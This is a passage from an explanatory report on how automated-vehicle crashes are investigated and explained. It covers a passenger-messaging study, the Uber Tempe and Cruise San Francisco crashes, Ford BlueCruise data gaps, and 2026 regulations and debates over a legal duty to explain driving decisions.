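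Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, tested a selective policy on 41 people aged 19 to 30, who rode as passengers in a virtual-reality simulation. Under one policy, a voice announced every event at once. Under the other, it announced the event immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, according to how much the event mattered and what the passenger was doing. The researchers had fixed these choices beforehand, so no program had to work out what was important. Each pair of figures gives the average rating, from 1 to 7, first with constant and then with selective messages:

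| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68, 1.49 | 4.71, 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90, 1.63 | 3.85, 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Immediate | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.02, 2.56 | 3.98, 4.22 |
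| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.34, 2.51 | 5.10, 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39, 2.20 | 3.56, 2.44 |

Overall, the selective policy cut the feeling of interruption from 3.71 to 2.14, and people found its choices more appropriate. They also found it less useful, with ratings falling from 4.51 to 3.71, almost entirely because of the silent cases. Waiting 20 seconds made messages less intrusive without clearly making them less useful, so delay looks like the better option for a passenger, but a driver at 50 km/h would travel 278 metres in that time.

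The emergency-vehicle row is a reason to treat the ratings with caution. Both policies played the same recording at the same moment, yet people rated it more than half a point higher for interruption, on a seven-point scale, under the selective policy. The message itself can't account for that difference. Perhaps a voice is more noticeable when it speaks less often.

Among passengers who were watching the road, pupils also widened more during the pedestrian and roadworks events when the car gave no message. Pupils widen with alertness and mental effort, so these passengers may have been making more effort to see what the car would do. They didn't report the silence as an interruption, so a ride without messages could be more comfortable and still take more effort.

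Average trust in the two policies was nearly the same, at 4.95 and 4.96, but passengers disagreed about which they trusted more. People who already trusted automated vehicles tended to trust the selective policy more than the constant one, and people who didn't tended to trust it less. The correlation was strong (r = 0.72). Some passengers found silence tactful. Others wanted to know that the car had detected the pedestrian, and one said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event".

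That passenger had a point, because a silent car may have detected the pedestrian and classed the event as too obvious to explain, or it may not have detected the pedestrian at all. A short tone or a mark on a screen could show which is the case without a full sentence, but only if it were triggered by the planner's response to the pedestrian and not by detection alone.

The cyclist case is harder for the selective approach. The car approached a cyclist and stopped, as it should, so nothing looked surprising from the driver's seat. A system that explained only surprising stops would not have explained this one, and the safety driver would have kept trusting a planner that was steering towards the cyclist. It is reasonable not to explain every ordinary stop to passengers, but a safety driver needs to be able to check those stops too, and an engineer needs them in the log.

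## What crash investigators and regulators need

A log that helps an engineer find a fault may later become evidence about a crash. Many researchers also say the law already requires automated vehicles to explain their decisions. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, write that vehicles need to explain how they construct their decisions "in order to be regulatory compliant across many jurisdictions". They cite the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and its ethics guidelines for AI.

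This is weak support for such a broad claim. The guidelines aren't binding. The GDPR gives people certain rights when a company uses a computer alone to make an important decision about them, such as whether to refuse them credit. A car's braking is hard to fit into that category. Kuznietsov and colleagues say it is unclear how far the GDPR covers automated processing of personal data in vehicles.

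People who say that a vehicle's behaviour "must be explained" may want any of four things:

- a record of what happened, such as the car's speed and whether the automated system was on
- a reconstruction of the cause, which may lie in the software, the road, the brakes or another driver
- a safety argument, which gives evidence that the design is safe enough to use
- a reason for one decision, such as why the network kept going when a cyclist was ahead

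Only one item on this list, the reason for a single decision, always requires an explanation of the decision model. That explanation is useful to an investigator only if it is faithful to how the model made the decision. Investigators can often establish the cause of a crash without such an explanation.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data:

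| Seconds before impact | Speed | The system classified her as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns |
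| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected her in good time and tracked her until the crash, but it never predicted that she would walk across the road. To estimate how something is moving, software needs at least two positions:

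velocity = ( position now − earlier position ) / time between them

Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so just after most changes it treated the woman crossing the road as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would move as that type of object usually does, which for a vehicle or a bicycle meant travelling along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

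At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. Uber said it added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. If braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the collision after that second, the system sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften the impact.

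The safety driver had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show until about a second before the crash. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each fault mattered. When the one-second delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking at once, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because braking could build up only gradually. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit. The discarded positions therefore probably mattered more than the suppressed second of braking. The limits also mattered, because police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact might just have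 avoided her, although a delay of a tenth of a second in the brakes would have used up the margin.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. This counterfactual test covered the whole vehicle and did not require explaining a neural network.

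Investigators got the facts from several separate sources. The driving system's logs contained the classifications, the predicted paths and the planned manoeuvres, including a swerve to the right that was no longer possible 0.3 seconds after the system planned it. A camera facing the driver showed where she was looking. Volvo's control modules recorded the car's motion independently, so investigators could check Uber's figures against that record. They also needed to know how the software worked, because the logs showed that the predicted path kept resetting but didn't show that the cause was a rule about discarding positions.

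The published timeline doesn't show why the software switched its classification each time between "vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle". Uber could fix the fault without knowing this, by making the software keep an object's past positions when its classification changes.

If a single network had turned camera images into a trajectory, investigators would still have had the video, the car's speed and the driver's glances. They would not have known whether the network had detected the woman or where it predicted she would go, because it would have produced no such outputs. They could have rerun the network on the same images with the bicycle edited out, if Uber had kept that version's weights.

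### San Francisco, 2023

The robotaxi company Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), had a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. It hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities commission. They describe the following sequence:

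1. A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian at about 22 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, at 18.6 mph.
2. To work out which part of the car had been hit, the collision software used the positions of objects it had been tracking just before the impact. The lidar sensors (which measure distance with laser light) could see only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly concluded that she had hit the side of the car.
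3. For a side impact, the software's rules called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but an error in its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. It therefore set off again after standing still for less than a tenth of a second.
5. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

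One of the car's cameras had her legs in view the whole time. Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident, so each part had apparently worked as designed.

Separate modules also let Exponent rule out a likely cause. In the last second or two before impact, the system repeatedly lost its classification of the woman as a pedestrian, much as Uber's had never found the right classification. Exponent concluded that this did not contribute to the dragging, because the collision software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a person. The system's error about her location did contribute.

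In the recall notice quoted by NHTSA, which covers 950 vehicles, Cruise attributed the unwanted pull-over to the "Collision Detection Subsystem." Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the update. If a single network had controlled the car, the logs would have shown it stopping and then moving off, with no entry for "side impact" and perhaps no use of a map. A recall notice might then have had to describe a retrained network and test results.

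Even these detailed logs reveal little about the learned parts of the system. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, a few seconds before the Nissan hit her. A neural network had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The logs contain this prediction but don't show what the network based it on. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to the acceleration because California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and this objection holds regardless of how the network made its prediction.

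A good record doesn't settle every dispute about the cause either. According to Exponent's summary, the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman cites a calculation in the same report that braking as soon as she entered the robotaxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided her completely. She was then 6.6 metres ahead, and a car travelling at 18.4 mph and braking at 8 m/s² needs 4.2 metres to stop. That leaves less than 0.3 seconds to detect her and apply the brakes, so whether the crash was avoidable depends on how fast people think a computer should react.

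Regulators also need to receive the record. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", not yet knowing that this was false. By morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who met regulators that day. Those employees played or tried to play a video that showed it, over internet connections that sometimes failed, but did not mention the dragging themselves. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

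### Two crashes that left few records

The test fleets and robotaxis run by Uber and Cruise recorded a great deal of data. Cars that people buy may record much less, as investigators found with Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes that killed three people in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford using BlueCruise drove into stationary vehicles at over 70 mph without braking.

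In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module recorded nothing of the crash, and investigators could not find out why. The data the car had sent to Ford ended five and a half minutes before the crash. In Philadelphia, the module saved only the last two seconds, with one low-resolution image per second, and the car travelled about 65 metres in that time. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. Without this help, the police and the NTSB could not have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

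Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the other crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted it. How manufacturers learn of crashes affects national statistics as well as individual investigations. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars transmitted, but Ford had not designed its data collection to detect such crashes. The gap in the counts may therefore reflect how the companies find out about crashes more than how safe their systems are.

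The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash mainly to a driver who was impaired, distracted and relying too much on the system. It didn't need to know why the software failed to respond to the stationary cars, which Ford's collision avoidance systems probably couldn't handle. The NTSB now recommends that NHTSA require Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of serious crashes and to record at least whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. A car could meet that minimum without recording whether it had detected the vehicle ahead.

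The NTSB is also investigating Waymo. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes how a driverless car hit a nine-year-old who ran out between stopped vehicles in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had minor injuries. The report gives the car's speed as 17 mph and states that it braked, but does not determine the cause.

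### What the law requires in December 2026

The newest international rules rely mainly on safety arguments. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, as two parallel texts. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which takes effect only in countries that adopt it into their own law. The treaty behind UN Regulations gives countries six months to object, so Regulation 185 was not yet in force at the start of December.

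Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft rules, describes the required "safety case" as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The manufacturer must also have a system for managing safety and must monitor its vehicles in use. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on these requirements than on tests with fixed pass marks. The draft guidance to the rules also covers driving performance, simulation and incident reporting, but GlobalAutoRegs's list of its contents doesn't include a duty to explain how a learned model reached a particular decision.

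The rules also provide for a data recorder. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a February proposal from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK on how the recorder should treat "detected objects". A list of detected objects allowed the NTSB to reconstruct the Tempe crash. However, a network that converts images directly into a trajectory may have no such list to record, or only an added one that did not influence the driving.

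The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation 2019/2144 requires automated vehicles to carry event data recorders, and Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 adds tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports on safety problems that arise in use. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to these rules. It classes AI safety components in vehicles as high-risk but doesn't apply its high-risk requirements to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The requirements include keeping logs and making a system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions about them, in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, but this right doesn't cover driving.

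Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than assign blame. It makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, an offence that could cover conduct like Cruise's silence about the dragging. The government plans to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027.

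US federal rules on crash data require less. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. But as the NTSB explains, the order doesn't require cars to detect or record such crashes. A separate regulation, Part 563, lists what an event data recorder must store if a car has one, including speed and braking but nothing about automation. In 2024, NHTSA decided to lengthen the pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20, which would show more of what the car did but not which system was driving.

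China's mandatory standard for recorders in automated vehicles, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026. It covers the car's motion, its surroundings and the state of the driving system. Under a pilot scheme that four ministries opened in 2023, manufacturers of Level 3 and Level 4 cars must also monitor their cars, report accidents and show that they can manage safety.

| Rules | Record | Cause of a crash | Safety argument | Reason for one decision |
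|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes | Reports on serious incidents | Yes | No |
| EU type-approval | Yes | Reports on serious incidents | Yes | No |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Yes, through detailed regulations | Yes, by inspectors | Evidence of safe and legal driving | No |
| US reporting order and Part 563 | In part | No, other powers cover this | No | No |
| China's recorder standard and pilot scheme | Yes | Accident reports | Evidence for entry to the scheme | No |

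None of these rules expressly requires a faithful explanation of a learned model. A manufacturer could still use such an explanation as evidence in its safety case, and an assessor with doubts could ask for one.

Technical standards go a little further, though they are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. When Kuznietsov and colleagues wrote their review, no standard explicitly addressed AI that learns to drive from data. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills much of that gap. It calls for an evidence-based argument that the AI parts of a vehicle are safe, and includes explainability as one property that may support the argument. UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product but lets the developer choose the technology and most of the evidence.

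IEEE 7001, from 2021, comes closest to requiring a faithful reason for an individual decision. It defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form its audience can understand. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for different audiences, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. At one of the middle levels, a user can ask why the system has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. But the standard doesn't provide a test to distinguish a faithful answer from a rationalization by a fluent language model.

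### Whether explanation should be a legal duty

The argument for a legal duty to explain is based on accountability. A court can ask a human driver who hits someone why they didn't stop. If a machine was driving, the injured person may have nobody to ask except the company that built it, which has the data and a strong interest in the answer. Kuznietsov and colleagues expect explanations to help regulators and courts assess whether a company took proper care and who is liable.

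The Tempe and San Francisco investigations could find causes without explaining a neural network's output because the systems had separate modules with readable outputs and hand-written rules between them. As developers merge those modules into single networks, investigators lose the classifications, predicted paths and collision types that they used to answer most of their questions. A duty that would have added little in 2018 could therefore matter much more for newer vehicles.

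Companies object that explanations would expose trade secrets. Cruise blacked out confidential business information in Exponent's public report, including parts of the descriptions of its planner and collision software. But Exponent could go through the crash data frame by frame with Cruise's own software, so secrecy limited what the public could check much more than what the investigators could. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in a 2025 case about credit scoring, holding that a company relying on trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

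Confidential access also has a drawback, because the public has to trust whoever gets it. Cruise chose and paid its own investigators, including the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) noticed that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's, although GM was also a client of the firm. If an independent agency had the power to demand the same data, the investigation would not depend on a company's choice of investigator.

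The harder objection is feasibility, because there is no agreed test for whether a sentence faithfully describes a network's decision, whereas a court can check whether a company kept a log. If the law required only a reason, the cheapest way to comply would be to attach a text generator that writes plausible ones. A judge might then treat "The car did not detect the cyclist because of glare" as a finding about the cause, when the generator wrote it only because people often say this. Lawmakers could require a concept layer to avoid this, but that would write one design into law, and the layer's named units can still carry hidden information.

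Supporters of a duty can reply that the law often uses standards nobody can measure exactly, such as "reasonable care", and that courts make them more precise over time. That works when judges can compare the conduct with their own experience of ordinary life. They have no such experience of the internal states of neural networks, so they would depend on experts who disagree about the methods.

A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. The law could require companies to keep the exact software version, the sensor data from before a crash and the times at which commands reached the brakes. It could also require them to let independent investigators rerun the decision with changes to the recorded scene. For a crash like the one in Tempe, investigators could remove the bicycle, move the woman to a crosswalk or make the scene brighter, and see whether the car slows down. They could also remove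 other objects one at a time or in groups, as in the search for actual causes. They could then report findings such as "Without the bicycle, the network brakes 2 seconds earlier", which the company's own experts could check by repeating the test. Investigators would still find only the causes they thought to test, and flaws introduced by editing the scene might affect the network's output.

The EU has also given companies a financial reason to be able to explain their vehicles' decisions. Its new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If someone makes a plausible claim for damages, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.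 The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claim is likely to be right but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove. A company that can't explain why its car failed to brake may therefore lose a case it could have won with better records.
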